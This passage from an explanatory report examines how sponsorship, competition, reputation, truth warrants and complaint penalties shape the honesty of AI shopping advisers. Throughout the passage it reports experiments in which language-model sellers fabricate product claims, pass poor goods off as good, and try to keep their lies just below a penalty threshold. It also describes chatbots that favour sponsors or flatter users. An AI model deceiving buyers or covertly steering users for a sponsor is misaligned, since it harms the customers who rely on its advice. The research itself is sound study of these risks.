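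This argument depends on where the sponsor's money comes from. If the sponsor can pay more because A costs less to supply, the commission steers customers towards a product that is cheaper to provide. If A costs just as much to supply but sells for more, the commission steers them towards a more expensive product with no saving in supply. The flights in Wu and colleagues' test look more like the second case, because the sponsored ticket cost far more and had no systematic advantage.

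Disclosure makes high commissions less effective, because customers who see one trust the recommendation less. In the example, this helps when the commission gap is 60 but can do harm when the gap is 20, since it may push the adviser away from the more efficient choice. Ottaviani says that disclosure is good policy when the adviser's future reputation doesn't matter. The formula explains why, since if $s$ is only 10, even a gap of 20 makes the adviser recommend A every time.

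A chatbot company has a reputation to protect, but users may rarely find out that a recommendation was poor, which weakens the company's incentive to give good ones. The theory also assumes that customers react to disclosure. Most of Salvi and colleagues' participants seem not to have reacted much to the labels, so disclosure by a persuasive chatbot may do both less good and less harm than the theory predicts.

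Commissions may also work differently when the adviser is a language model. In Wu and colleagues' tests, naming a sponsor in the prompt was often enough to change the recommendation, and the size of the commission mattered less. If so, sponsors would compete mainly to be named in the prompt, and the website's owner would decide whether to name the highest bidder or the best-value airline.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic fund their chatbots

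OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that adults on the free and cheapest paid plans may see them, while the more expensive plans have none. Free users can opt out in exchange for fewer daily messages. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. The company's other income comes from subscriptions, business customers and developers who pay for access to its models. In October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reported that the advertising programme covered 89 countries.

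OpenAI says that advertisements "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It labels them as sponsored, displays them separately from the answer, and keeps them away from topics such as health and politics. It chooses them based on the current conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to advertisements. A language model helps by interpreting the conversation and nominating advertisements. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes the auctions that follow. EconoTimes reports that the advertising system runs separately from the one that writes the answers.

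If the separation works as OpenAI describes, it avoids the conflict in Wu and colleagues' tests, where the same model advised the customer and promoted the sponsor. Those tests more closely resemble a shop or booking site writing its own instructions for a model. OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT doesn't stop another company from telling an OpenAI model to favour a sponsor.

Anthropic has chosen not to carry advertising. *Claude is a space to think* says that Claude will show no sponsored links and that advertisers will not influence its answers. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions. The paper gives the example of a user who has trouble sleeping. An assistant with advertising has a reason to look for something to sell the user, whereas one without it can just look for the cause.

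Anthropic also objects to advertisements that are separate from the answers, because they reward a company for how long people spend with its chatbot and how often they return. The most useful conversation may be short. MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* reports that OpenAI's advertising principles rule out optimising for engagement. That commitment addresses the objection directly, but to keep it the company must ignore a measure that affects its revenue, and outsiders cannot easily check whether it does.

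Subscriptions don't remove this incentive entirely. Anthropic says Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer", but a company that depends on renewals also gains from answers people merely enjoy. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate sycophantic answers more highly. Anthropic also leaves open the possibility of changing its mind, and promises to explain its reasons if it does.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak evidence that the answers stayed independent, since most participants in Salvi and colleagues' study did not notice that a chatbot was steering them. A better test would be to send the same shopping questions to ChatGPT accounts with and without advertisements, and check whether the answers favour advertisers. The accounts would have to use the same model, because different models may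 recommend different products for reasons unrelated to advertising.

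## When does competition make AI advice more honest?

A chatbot that favours one airline can mislead a traveller who consults nothing else. If a second chatbot favours a different airline, each can promote its own airline by revealing what the other leaves out. Economists have identified when such competition reveals the facts, and computer scientists have recently extended the theory to companies that provide AI advice. Their theorems are the strongest argument for competition, and they apply when the advisers are biased in different directions and users can tell good advice from bad.

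### One biased adviser, then two

In the standard theory of persuasion, an adviser chooses in advance what it will tell the user in each situation. The user knows this policy, so the adviser can leave her uninformed but cannot systematically fool her.

Suppose that 30% of people with a certain symptom need treatment. A patient who gets no advice declines treatment and is right 70% of the time. Now suppose patients consult an adviser that earns money from treatments. Its best policy is to recommend treatment to everyone who needs it and to three-sevenths of those who don't. Half of the patients who get the recommendation need treatment, which is just enough to persuade them to accept. As a result, 60% of patients are treated, twice as many as need it, and patients still make the right decision only 70% of the time.

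*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a longer version of this problem. A user guesses the answers to several yes-or-no questions, and a single AI adviser wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. If the answers are unrelated, the adviser's best policy leaves her no better off than guessing alone. She can gain when the answers are related, but she never gets more than one and a half times as many right as she would alone. In the paper's six-question example, she gets about 26% more right.

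A second adviser changes the result. Suppose an insurer that wants to avoid paying for treatments also advises the patients. It gains by identifying the 30% of patients who were about to accept a treatment they didn't need, and once it does, every patient knows whether they need the treatment. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) finds that in most conflicts between directly opposed advisers, users learn the truth. If there are only two possible states of the world, as here, they always learn it, as long as at least one adviser cares what the user believes.

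### When an extra adviser cannot reduce information

Most competitors' aims are not exactly opposed. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) allows them to have any aims. In its model, several senders each choose a test of the facts at the same time. The tests cost nothing, everyone sees the results, and no sender has inside information when it chooses.

Competition can reduce information even under these favourable conditions. In one of their examples, two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for any customer. Half the customers always buy whichever drug looks better. The other half buy it only if its chance of working well is above 50%. Each company can either reveal whether its own drug works for each customer or reveal nothing. The table shows the share of customers who buy from company 1 and company 2.

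| | Company 2 reveals nothing | Company 2 reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 reveals nothing | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| Company 1 reveals | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

Each company sells more by revealing nothing, whatever the other does, so customers learn nothing. If the companies colluded to maximise total sales, both would reveal their results. They would also reveal results if they competed but could test each other's drugs, because each would gain by publishing its rival's.

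Gentzkow and Kamenica identify the condition that separates these cases. Each sender must be able, whatever the others do, to produce alone any more informative outcome that the senders could produce together. When this holds, collusion can never be more informative than competition, whatever the senders want. If it were, at least one sender would prefer the collusive outcome and could produce it alone. If all senders can also run the same tests, adding a sender never makes the least informative equilibrium less informative.

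The condition is hard to meet, and it fits some AI markets better than others. The merchants in Yang and colleagues' marketplace could describe only their own products, just as the drug companies could test only their own drugs. A general chatbot can discuss anyone's products, so it comes closer to meeting the condition, unless it lacks information that a rival has.

Having many sellers may help where the condition fails. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models similar sellers who reveal information about their own offers. Each reveals more as the number of sellers grows, approaching full disclosure as that number goes to infinity. Wu and Ye found some experimental support for the basic idea in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*. Two competing senders who revealed information in turn revealed more in total than one sender did.

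### Why commitment matters

Competition reveals the truth only if users have some reason to believe the adviser that tells it. Suppose the adviser that profits from treatments could change its policy at any time. Once patients accepted its recommendations, it would recommend treatment to everyone. Patients would foresee this and ignore its advice. The insurer would have the same problem, because patients would expect it to call every treatment unnecessary.

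Provable results can take the place of public tests. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016), senders see their test results privately and can withhold them but not invent them. They can also run any test they like. Under these conditions, more competition never makes the set of possible outcomes less informative, because a sender can always add to what others have revealed but cannot remove any of it.

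Language models weaken both parts of that reasoning because they can invent evidence, as Wei and colleagues' prosecutors did, and bury a rival's evidence in text that takes almost no effort to produce. Gentzkow and Kamenica acknowledge that their model implicitly assumes no sender can drown out another.

### Advisers whose biases average out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI providers. Each provider commits to a conversation policy, such as a trained model together with its safety rules. The user knows the policies, talks to the models and then chooses an action $a$. The action's value to her depends on the state of the world $y$, and the providers have information about $y$ that she lacks.

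Let $u_A(a,y)$ be the user's benefit and $U_i(a,y)$ the benefit to provider $i$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. No provider needs to want what the user wants, but some weighted average of the providers must come close. Formally, there must be weights $w_i \ge 0$ that sum to one, and a constant $c$, such that for every action and state

$$\left|\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i U_i(a,y) + c - u_A(a,y)\right| \le \varepsilon.$$

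All such weighted averages together form the convex hull of the providers' aims, so the condition requires the user's aims to lie in or near that hull, apart from a constant. Nobody in the market has to know the weights.

The proof is short. In equilibrium, no provider can gain by switching to the policy that would be best for the user. A weighted average of the providers therefore cannot gain either. But that average wants almost exactly what the user wants, so the user cannot be missing much. Allowing for an error of up to $\varepsilon$ on each side of the comparison, her expected benefit is at least

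$$\text{benefit with a perfectly aligned provider} - 2\varepsilon.$$

Collina and colleagues prove versions of this for three situations:

- The user consults every provider, and a perfectly aligned provider could have led her to the best action given everything that she and the providers know. She comes within $2\varepsilon$ of that result in every equilibrium.
- An aligned provider could have told her only roughly how good each action is. She reports her beliefs honestly and usually, though not always, picks the action that looks best. She still does almost as well if the conversation is long enough and her information largely overlaps with the providers'.
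- She tests all the providers and then uses only the best one. She comes within $2\varepsilon$ of what a perfectly aligned provider would have given her, with no assumptions about how much she could learn.

The result for users who sometimes choose badly gives little practical assurance. With three possible actions, the formula requires about 900 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee, with 99% confidence, that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. Real conversations may reach that accuracy far sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The version of the theorem in which the user tests several providers and keeps one needs the fewest assumptions and is closer to how a business buys software.

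Collecting biased opinions is not enough. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer when the defendant has a two-thirds chance of being guilty. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, and the defence lawyer reveals just enough to get half of the guilty acquitted along with the innocent. The judge then reaches the right verdict two-thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone. If the lawyers respond to each other, the judge always reaches the right verdict. Two newspapers with opposite slants can inform a reader who compares them without responding to each other, but only because each prints what the other omits.

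### Two sponsored drugs, or neither

A doctor asks two AI advisers whether a patient should take drug A or drug B. Each adviser cares about the patient's benefit $u$, but also gains a bonus $\beta$ if the doctor chooses its own sponsor's drug. With equal weights, the average of their aims is

$$\tfrac12 U_1 + \tfrac12 U_2 = u + \tfrac{\beta}{2}$$

whichever drug the doctor chooses. Subtracting the constant $\beta/2$ leaves exactly the patient's benefit, so $\varepsilon = 0$. Both advisers are biased, but the market satisfies the condition perfectly.

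Now suppose that the patient could also take no drug.

| Choice | Adviser 1's bonus | Adviser 2's bonus | Average bonus | After subtracting $\beta/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | $\beta$ | 0 | $\beta/2$ | $+\beta/4$ |
| Drug B | 0 | $\beta$ | $\beta/2$ | $+\beta/4$ |
| No drug | 0 | 0 | 0 | $-\beta/4$ |

The average now favours taking a drug by $\beta/2$. A constant can't remove a difference between choices, and the best one leaves an error of $\beta/4$ in each direction, so the theorem's bound on the patient's loss is $\beta/2$. Collina and colleagues use a similar example and argue that the biases cancel if every relevant drug company takes part, but this is true only if the doctor always prescribes something. Adding a third adviser that gains $\beta$ when the patient takes nothing, perhaps one run by an insurer, would stop the average from favouring any choice.

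The guarantee describes the worst case, so the bias won't necessarily survive. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.2, and some patients would recover without treatment and lose 0.05 from a drug's side effects. If doctors who see no difference between the drugs toss a coin, each adviser expects a bonus of 0.1 from each of these patients. An adviser who pointed out that the patient needs no drug would lose that 0.1 and gain only 0.05, so both keep quiet. If doctors always chose drug A in such cases, the adviser sponsored by drug B would have no bonus to lose and would speak up.

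A bias that every provider shares in full is worse. Suppose each provider gains $\beta$ whenever the user relies on AI advice instead of seeing a doctor. Every weighted average then contains the whole bonus, so $\varepsilon$ is $\beta/2$ and the user could lose up to $\beta$, whether there is one such provider or twenty. A single provider without the bias would be enough to satisfy the condition, because all the weight in the average could go to that provider.

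### Testing the condition on language models

Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of imperfect models come closer to a person's values than any one of them does. In one test, a language model told to judge like an ordinary person scored 1,000 moral scenarios, and its scores represented the user's values. The "providers" were 100 copies of the model with reworded instructions. In another test, people's average film ratings represented the user's values, and the providers' ratings came from 100 differently worded prompts.

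The best weighted average had a mean squared error 52% lower than the best single provider's on the moral scenarios and 71% lower on the films, which means its typical error was about 31% and 46% smaller. A simple average did poorly, and on the films it was worse than the best single provider. Weighted combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did.

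These results show that the condition is easier to meet than aligning a single model, but they don't show that real markets meet it. The theorems require the error to be small for every action and state, whereas the tests measured average errors. Rewording a prompt also produces errors in different directions, while commercial interests may bias every provider in the same direction.

Averaging out mistakes can take many models, even when the models err in different directions. Collina and colleagues calculate how many models are guaranteed to be enough if each is right on average and their errors are independent. With three actions and ten states, about 1,400 models are enough to keep $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 with 95% confidence. Fewer may be enough in practice, especially with well-chosen weights, but models that companies train on similar data are unlikely to have independent errors.

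They also computed equilibria for small markets of up to six providers, using tables of numbers to represent the providers' aims and no language models. Each provider started with the policy it liked best, and the user picked the one that served her best. The others then took turns offering policies that were better both for themselves and for her. Her benefit never fell below the theoretical minimum and usually exceeded it. In most cases, adding a second provider greatly increased her benefit. In Chile's vehicle inspections, the first rival also had the largest effect, but it made inspectors more lenient.

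### What providers and users have to do

Collina and colleagues justify assuming commitment because training a model is expensive and its parameters stay fixed after release. This is reasonable for the model but less so for its advice, since a deployer can rewrite a prompt in a minute and a company can change which sponsor its chatbot favours without telling anyone. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that theoretical models that don't assume commitment may become more relevant as AI agents keep more memory and change over time.

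Users face greater demands, since they must know how each provider behaves, draw correct conclusions from what it tells them and choose the provider that benefits them most. The proof for a user who keeps one provider depends on these abilities. If she is getting poor advice, a rival can win her over with better advice only if she recognises that it is better.

People may instead choose the advice they like, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments with sycophantic chatbots suggest. A provider that switches to the most beneficial policy may then lose users, and competition would push providers towards whatever users enjoy. In some markets, buyers can judge an expert's incentives from prices, for example when the expert earns the same markup on every option. But most chatbots charge the same whatever they recommend, so users can't judge their incentives this way.

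The providers in these theorems also care about what the user does, not about whether she chose them. A real company wants her to choose it, which gives it a stronger reason to offer the best advice if she judges by results, or to flatter her if she judges by how much she likes the advice.

### Many users, one policy or many

Users also want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares providers that can treat each user differently (for example, through an account-based chatbot that remembers its users) with providers that must offer everyone the same policy (for example, through a model that anyone can download).

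One of their examples shows why the difference matters. Two users face the same choice, and each does nothing unless a provider informs her. With the payoffs rescaled to whole numbers, provider 1 gains 1 if user 1 chooses correctly and 2 if user 2 does nothing. Provider 2's payoffs are the same with the users swapped. If neither provider reveals anything, each provider gains 2. A provider with a single public policy cannot inform one user without informing the other. Informing both would reduce its gain to 1, so both providers stay silent.

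If the providers can personalise, provider 1 can inform user 1 and leave user 2 uninformed, raising its gain from 2 to 3. Provider 2 has the same incentive to inform user 2. Competition therefore leaves both users informed, which is better for them, but reduces each provider's gain to 1.

More generally, the paper proves that personalisation gives every user a result close to that of an aligned provider if two conditions hold. Each provider's aims must split into separate parts for each user, and a weighted sum of the parts concerning her must be close to what she wants. New users with unusual aims can't undo this guarantee, though they can when everyone gets the same policy. The guarantee covers only information that the relevant providers share, so if only one company knows about a drug's side effect, competition may not reveal it.

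Personalisation looked harmful in the market for news because a chatbot could slant its answer towards each user's existing beliefs. It helps here because the theory assumes that users choose the most beneficial advice. If users preferred agreement instead, personalisation would let providers compete to agree with each of them.

The paper again used survey data to check the condition, with demographic groups as users and language models as providers. The fit improved with more models but was worse for some groups than others. Among political groups, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest to match. A market could therefore serve most users well while giving some a weaker guarantee.

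### When a larger company can offer less

Competition can also fail when providers have no bias. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models two platforms that want only to attract as many users as possible. Each platform chooses an algorithm that recommends options and learns from how well they turn out. Users then choose the platform that will benefit them most.

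Let $R_A(n)$ be the benefit a user gets from algorithm $A$ when $n$ people use it. With one user, competition works perfectly, and both platforms must offer her the best algorithm. With $N$ users and separate data, the benefit $Q$ to each user in equilibrium can fall anywhere in the range

$$\max_A R_A(1) \;\le\; Q \;\le\; \max_A R_A(N).$$

Suppose the best algorithm would give good recommendations 90% of the time with everyone's data, but only 60% of the time with one person's data. A platform that has all the users can keep them with an algorithm that gives good recommendations 65% of the time, because anyone who switched to the better algorithm on their own would get them only 60% of the time. Users would all be better off if they switched together, but no individual has a reason to go first.

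If a dominant AI adviser is better than its rivals, it could favour sponsors until its advice is only as good as theirs, and its users would still have no reason to leave. The size of its lead depends on how much it learns from its own users. Language models get much of their ability from text that many companies can obtain, so a new chatbot may start out nearly as good as an established one. The lead is probably larger for recommendations that depend on records of what earlier customers bought and liked.

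Regulators could make the platforms share their data, but Jagadeesan and colleagues show that platforms would then compete by experimenting too little. A user who tries an unfamiliar option bears the risk, while everyone benefits from the information. When data is shared, each user therefore prefers a platform that takes fewer risks with her and learns from the other platform's users. In the cases they construct, every equilibrium in which both platforms use the same algorithm gives users less than they could have had.

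## Can reputation, warrants and penalties keep AI sellers honest?

Rivals expose a false claim only if they can check it and would gain from exposing it, so marketplaces also try to deter lying themselves. They can publish sellers' records, let sellers stake money on their claims, or penalise sellers that attract complaints. Most experiments on these rules tell the AI sellers to maximise profit or sales and never ask them to be truthful. They therefore show how well the rules work without an honesty instruction, but not how well they work when combined with one.

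### Why an honest seller needs a profit to lose

As with the credit-rating agencies, fear of a bad reputation deters a seller from lying only if it would lose more in future profits than it gains from the lie. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) works out when this holds for a firm that could secretly break its promises, for example by cutting quality.

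Suppose a good product costs $c_H$ to make and a poor one costs $c_L$, and buyers pay $p$ for anything the seller describes as good. A seller that passes off a poor product as good saves $c_H - c_L$ today, but its customers then leave for ever. With an interest rate of $r$ per period, honesty pays when

$$\frac{p - c_H}{r} \ge c_H - c_L.$$

The left side is the value today of the honest seller's future profits. If the products cost 4 and 2 and $r$ is 10%, the honest seller needs a margin of at least 0.20, or a price of at least 4.20. If a price war pushes the price down to 4, the seller has no future profit to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler conclude that reliable quality generally requires a price above the perfectly competitive one. They also treat advertising as a sign of reliability, because a firm that loses its customers by cheating cannot recover what it spent on advertising.

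Carl Shapiro's 1983 model of reputation explains why newcomers don't compete this margin away. Buyers don't yet trust a new seller, so at first it has to sell good products at the price of poor ones, and its later profits repay that loss. A seller that could get a good name for free could cheat, abandon the name and start again.

Thin margins matter less when a lie wins customers without cutting costs, as when a merchant adds "organic" to the listing for an unchanged shirt. Suppose the merchant has $n$ customers per period and the lie brings in $S$ more before buyers find out. With a margin of $m$ per sale and a discount rate of $r$ per period, the merchant gains $mS$ now and loses $mn/r$ in later profits. The margin cancels out, so lying is profitable only if $S$ is greater than $n/r$, however low prices are. A price war can still make the lie tempting if the merchant expects to go bankrupt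 and so has few future profits to lose.

Some language models seem prone to ruinous price wars. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated five AI firms selling the same good for 365 days, with three runs of each version of the market. When customers compared three firms' prices, 87% of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67% of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt, while all firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 survived, with prices at nearly twice the unit cost. But when customers compared all five prices, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even when the prompt told all five to keep prices above cost. The firms made no claims about quality, so the experiment shows only that AI sellers can destroy the profits that reputation depends on.

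*Quality-Ensuring Profits* shows that a firm may stay honest to avoid losing current sales as well as future ones, because some buyers can judge quality before they pay.

### When one seller has many names

Karten and colleagues used a second market to test what happens when seller names are easy to obtain. Twelve AI sellers offered used cars to twelve AI buyers over 50 rounds, and one deceptive operator controlled up to nine of the sellers. The operator sold only poor cars, worth about $5,000 each, and advertised them as better ones. A car in mint condition cost at least $42,500.

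Buyers rated sellers after each purchase, and a seller's reputation was the share of its last ten ratings that were positive. When the reputation of one of the operator's identities fell below 0.3, the operator replaced that identity with a new one that started at 0.8. In Shapiro's terms, the marketplace gave new sellers a good reputation they had not earned. It could have started newcomers lower, but honest newcomers would then have struggled too.

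Even so, honest sellers had nearly perfect reputations, while those of the operator's identities fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues report that buyers made no systematic use of this difference. With nine fraudulent sellers, fraud accounted for 10% to 17% of revenue, and buyers made about six purchases per round, compared with ten when there were three fraudulent sellers.

Those figures also show that buyers avoided most of the fraud, since three-quarters of the sellers were fraudulent. Buyers may have judged sellers by their descriptions and prices instead of their ratings. Karten and colleagues also ran markets with hidden ratings, which could show how much the ratings helped, but they don't report the results.

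When half the sellers were fraudulent, buyers were given a prompt that listed typical prices for each grade of car and warned about misleading descriptions. This cut fraud's share of revenue by about 30%. Training a small model as a buyer raised its detection rate from 88% to 92%. But the operator had instructed the fraudulent sellers to deceive, so the experiment tests buyers' defences and not whether a seller would start lying by itself.

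Recognising a seller from earlier purchases doesn't help if buyers don't act on what they learned, as Erlei and Meub found with GPT-5.1 in their credence-goods game.

### Staking money on a claim

A truth warrant is money that a seller stakes on a claim and loses if a buyer shows the claim is false. The penalty is attached to the claim, so the seller cannot escape it by taking a new name. Ordinary guarantees work similarly, and Truth on the Market's *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* cites evidence that guarantees can signal quality and bring firms more business.

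In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues tested warrants in a market where the 2024 model GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers. Sellers could make good products at a cost of 4 or poor ones at a cost of 2. The platform fixed the price at 8 for products advertised as good and 3 for those advertised as poor. A good product was worth 12 to a buyer, and a poor one was worth 4.

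In some of the markets, sellers could add a warrant by staking 8 on a claim that a product was good. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge the claim and would receive the stake if the claim was false.

| What the seller does | Seller earns | Buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product as good | 4 | 4 |
| Sells a poor product as poor | 1 | 1 |
| Sells a poor product as good | 6 | −4 |
| Sells a poor product as good with a warrant, and loses a challenge | −2 | 3 |

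If buyers challenge a share $q$ of the lies that sellers back with a warrant, each of these lies earns $6 - 8q$ on average. An honest sale earns 4, so lying earns less once buyers challenge more than a quarter of these lies.

The threshold of a quarter applies to a single product, but sellers also had a production budget of 18 per round. That could pay for four good products, which earned 16, or nine poor ones, which would earn $54 - 72q$ if the seller lied about them all. If stakes didn't come out of the same budget, honesty earned more over a whole round only when buyers challenged more than about 53% of warranted lies.

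In theory, a price war should weaken warrants less than it weakens reputation. If the price of a good product fell from 8 to 5, an honest sale would earn 1 and a lie 3, so the seller would still gain only 2 by lying. At the same challenge rate of one in four, a stake of 8 would outweigh that gain.

### What GPT-4o did with warrants

Over ten rounds, sellers made an average of 45.8 false sales out of 357 with ratings alone, and 14.0 out of about 462 when warrants were also available. Buyers' total gain nearly doubled, and sellers' total profit rose by about a third.

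Part of this difference may be due to how the market worked. Every product sold, and ratings did not affect prices, so a bad rating did not reduce the seller's profit. A seller that maximised profit would have lied about everything, yet false sales made up only 13% of the total. Sellers were told in their prompt that a higher rating might attract more buyers, which may have kept them more honest than their real incentives would have.

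Warrants had a similar weakness. They were optional, so a seller could lie without offering a warrant and earn 6. To prevent this, buyers would have to reject any claim that a product is good unless it came with a warrant, which GPT-4o's buyers didn't do.

The reported profits suggest that no seller lost its stake to a buyer's challenge. With warrants, the 14 false sales earned 84 in total, or exactly 6 each, though the totals may leave out forfeited stakes. Warrants may have worked by making sellers expect a penalty, or by putting the word "truth" in their prompts.

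Lei and colleagues ran each market only five times. In their main comparison, sellers listed an average of 45.8 false products with ratings alone and 14.0 with warrants. In another set of runs with ratings alone, the average was 131.6, nearly three times as high. Such a large gap between similar markets makes it harder to attribute the whole drop in the main comparison to warrants.

When the researchers interviewed the sellers in those additional runs, every seller said it would switch to low quality in a final round. But the question described the switch as a way to maximise profit, and selling a poor product isn't fraud if the seller describes it accurately. Human sellers do behave worse when they are about to leave, though. The paper cites a finding that negative feedback on eBay sellers rises by 44% before they exit.

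Lei and colleagues then sent the sellers messages describing financial pressure.

| Message to sellers | False sales, ratings only | False sales, ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Platform fees have risen | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Competitors have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warrants seemed to give little protection in the price war, but the difference between the price-war figure and the others may be due to chance, since false sales varied widely between runs (the standard deviation with warrants was 7.8).

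The price war was only a message that competitors had cut prices by 18% to 25%. The platform kept every price fixed, so an honest sale still earned 4, and the experiment doesn't test Klein and Leffler's argument about shrinking margins. The sellers with warrants mostly responded honestly, selling 197 poor products described as poor, compared with 83 when they received no message.

The pressure tests also let sellers talk to each other. With ratings alone, false sales were far lower in these tests than in the main comparison, although we would expect pressure to raise them. Conversation may have made sellers more honest, but Lei and colleagues didn't test conversation without a pressure message. The paper is inconsistent about whether sellers could communicate in the main comparison.

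### Warrants with human buyers

People seem willing to pay for a warrant. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) report in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* that staked claims limited deception by AI agents in a marketplace with 250 human participants.

A working paper by the same researchers, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), describes an experiment with the same number of participants, and the two papers may share data. In this version, people bought from seven scripted bots. One always cheated, and another, called the "politician", sold good products for two rounds and then poor ones until it had fooled somebody. Lei and colleagues describe the sellers in the earlier experiment as language models. If those sellers were also scripted bots, that experiment shows how people respond to warrants, but not whether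 a warrant makes a language model more honest.

Products with a warrant sold better even though they cost 12 instead of 10. In a game of seven rounds, a warrant was associated with about 0.31 more sales per product per round and a first sale about 3.3 rounds earlier. A new seller with no ratings could therefore win trust sooner. The paper calls warrants nearly twice as effective as ratings, but that ratio compares having a warrant with a one-unit increase in rating, so it depends on the size of the unit.

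Buyers were worse off in the market with warrants. They paid 20% more for warranted products but had no more money to spend, and total sales fell by 11.4%. Some also challenged true claims, hoping to win the stake, and lost the fee. The draft paper reports fewer false claims with warrants but notes that this result still needs statistical testing.

### A penalty based on complaints

A warrant requires somebody to decide whether a claim is true. In both warrant experiments, the computer judged every claim correctly. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for use by a platform that sees only complaints, some of which are mistaken.

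Let $r$ now stand for a merchant's reputation, between 0 and 1, and $D$ for its complaint rate. After each round, the platform lowers the merchant's reputation by

$$P = c(1 + \lambda r)\,\max(0,\, D - \tau).$$

- $\tau$ is the complaint rate that the platform forgives. In the simulations it was about 7.5%, because satisfied buyers complained by mistake about 5% of the time.
- $\max(0, D - \tau)$ is the complaint rate above that tolerance. A merchant below it loses nothing.
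- $c$ sets the overall strength of the penalty.
- $1 + \lambda r$ makes the penalty larger for merchants with better reputations. Buyers question a trusted merchant's claims less, so the same amount of lying produces fewer complaints.

Yang and colleagues set $\lambda$ at about 3.6. If 17.5% of buyers complain, a merchant with no reputation loses $0.10c$, while one with a perfect reputation loses $0.46c$. This value of $\lambda$ comes from an assumption about how trust affects complaints, and a platform could not check that assumption from complaints alone.

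A merchant's reputation recovers gradually when complaints stop. Fewer buyers see listings from merchants with lower reputations, so the penalty can protect buyers even if a merchant keeps lying.

The penalty alone barely changed what the merchants wrote. Yang and colleagues sent some penalised merchants a generic reminder to review their work, and they fabricated about as much as merchants who got the same reminder but no penalty. The researchers sent other penalised merchants the more specific note described earlier, blaming their last change and telling them to reverse it.

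When a version of this note stayed in the prompt, fabrication was 57 and 62 percentage points lower for the two open models, and 17 and 34 points lower for the two closed ones. The fabricated share of added claims settled at 16% for Gemma and 20% for Llama. When the note appeared only in the round after their reputations fell, merchants started fabricating again once their reputations had recovered.

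Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest rather than obedience, because the note never mentions honesty. But the note does include an order to undo the merchant's last change, which the generic reminder did not, so the merchants may just have been following that order.

The penalty's effect on buyers is less clear. Yang and colleagues define consumer harm as the share of buyers who choose a listing they would have rejected if they had seen only its true attributes. They compared seven policies, including no penalty, and their penalty had the best combined result for buyers and honest sellers with all four models. But they plot these results without stating the figures, and every merchant in the comparison received the corrective note, so the study doesn't show how much harm the penalty would prevent without the note.

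The benefit to honest sellers is clearer. They kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 89% when Yang and colleagues removed the tolerance $\tau$ and 91% under a constant penalty.

A merchant could try to exploit the tolerance by keeping its lies just below it. When Yang and colleagues told models to do this, the models misjudged the limit. Between 47% and 77% of their added claims were false, and their reputations collapsed, but they still misled 24% to 35% of buyers. A merchant that calculated the limit perfectly would avoid the penalty but mislead only about 2.3% of buyers.

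The penalty also applies only if misled buyers complain more often than the tolerance allows. They may complain about a watch case that isn't silicone, but probably not about cotton that isn't organic. If the claim about the cotton were warranted, they would need a laboratory test to prove it false. Neither penalties nor warrants do much to keep sellers honest about claims that buyers can never check.

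The shop in these simulations had no owner. A real owner would see sales fall and could rewrite the prompt, switch models or add the corrective note, so a penalty might work better than it did on the models alone.

### What the law adds

Consumer-protection law also holds a business responsible for false claims made by the model it uses. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision.

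The FTC doesn't have to prove that the business intended to deceive, so it doesn't have to settle whether a language model can lie. Sellers also need a reasonable basis for objective claims, so the claim about the silicone watch case could get a shop into trouble even if it were true.

A business cannot easily shift the blame to its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind American courts, and it leaves open when a model's developer should share responsibility with the business that deployed it.

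A legal penalty can deter fraud by making it less profitable than honesty, even if fraud still makes money. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* includes this case. In Lei and colleagues' market, a lie earned 2 more than an honest sale, so an average penalty slightly above 2 per lie would be enough. But if regulators caught only one lie in fifty, the penalty for each lie caught would have to exceed 100, more than twelve times the price of the product.

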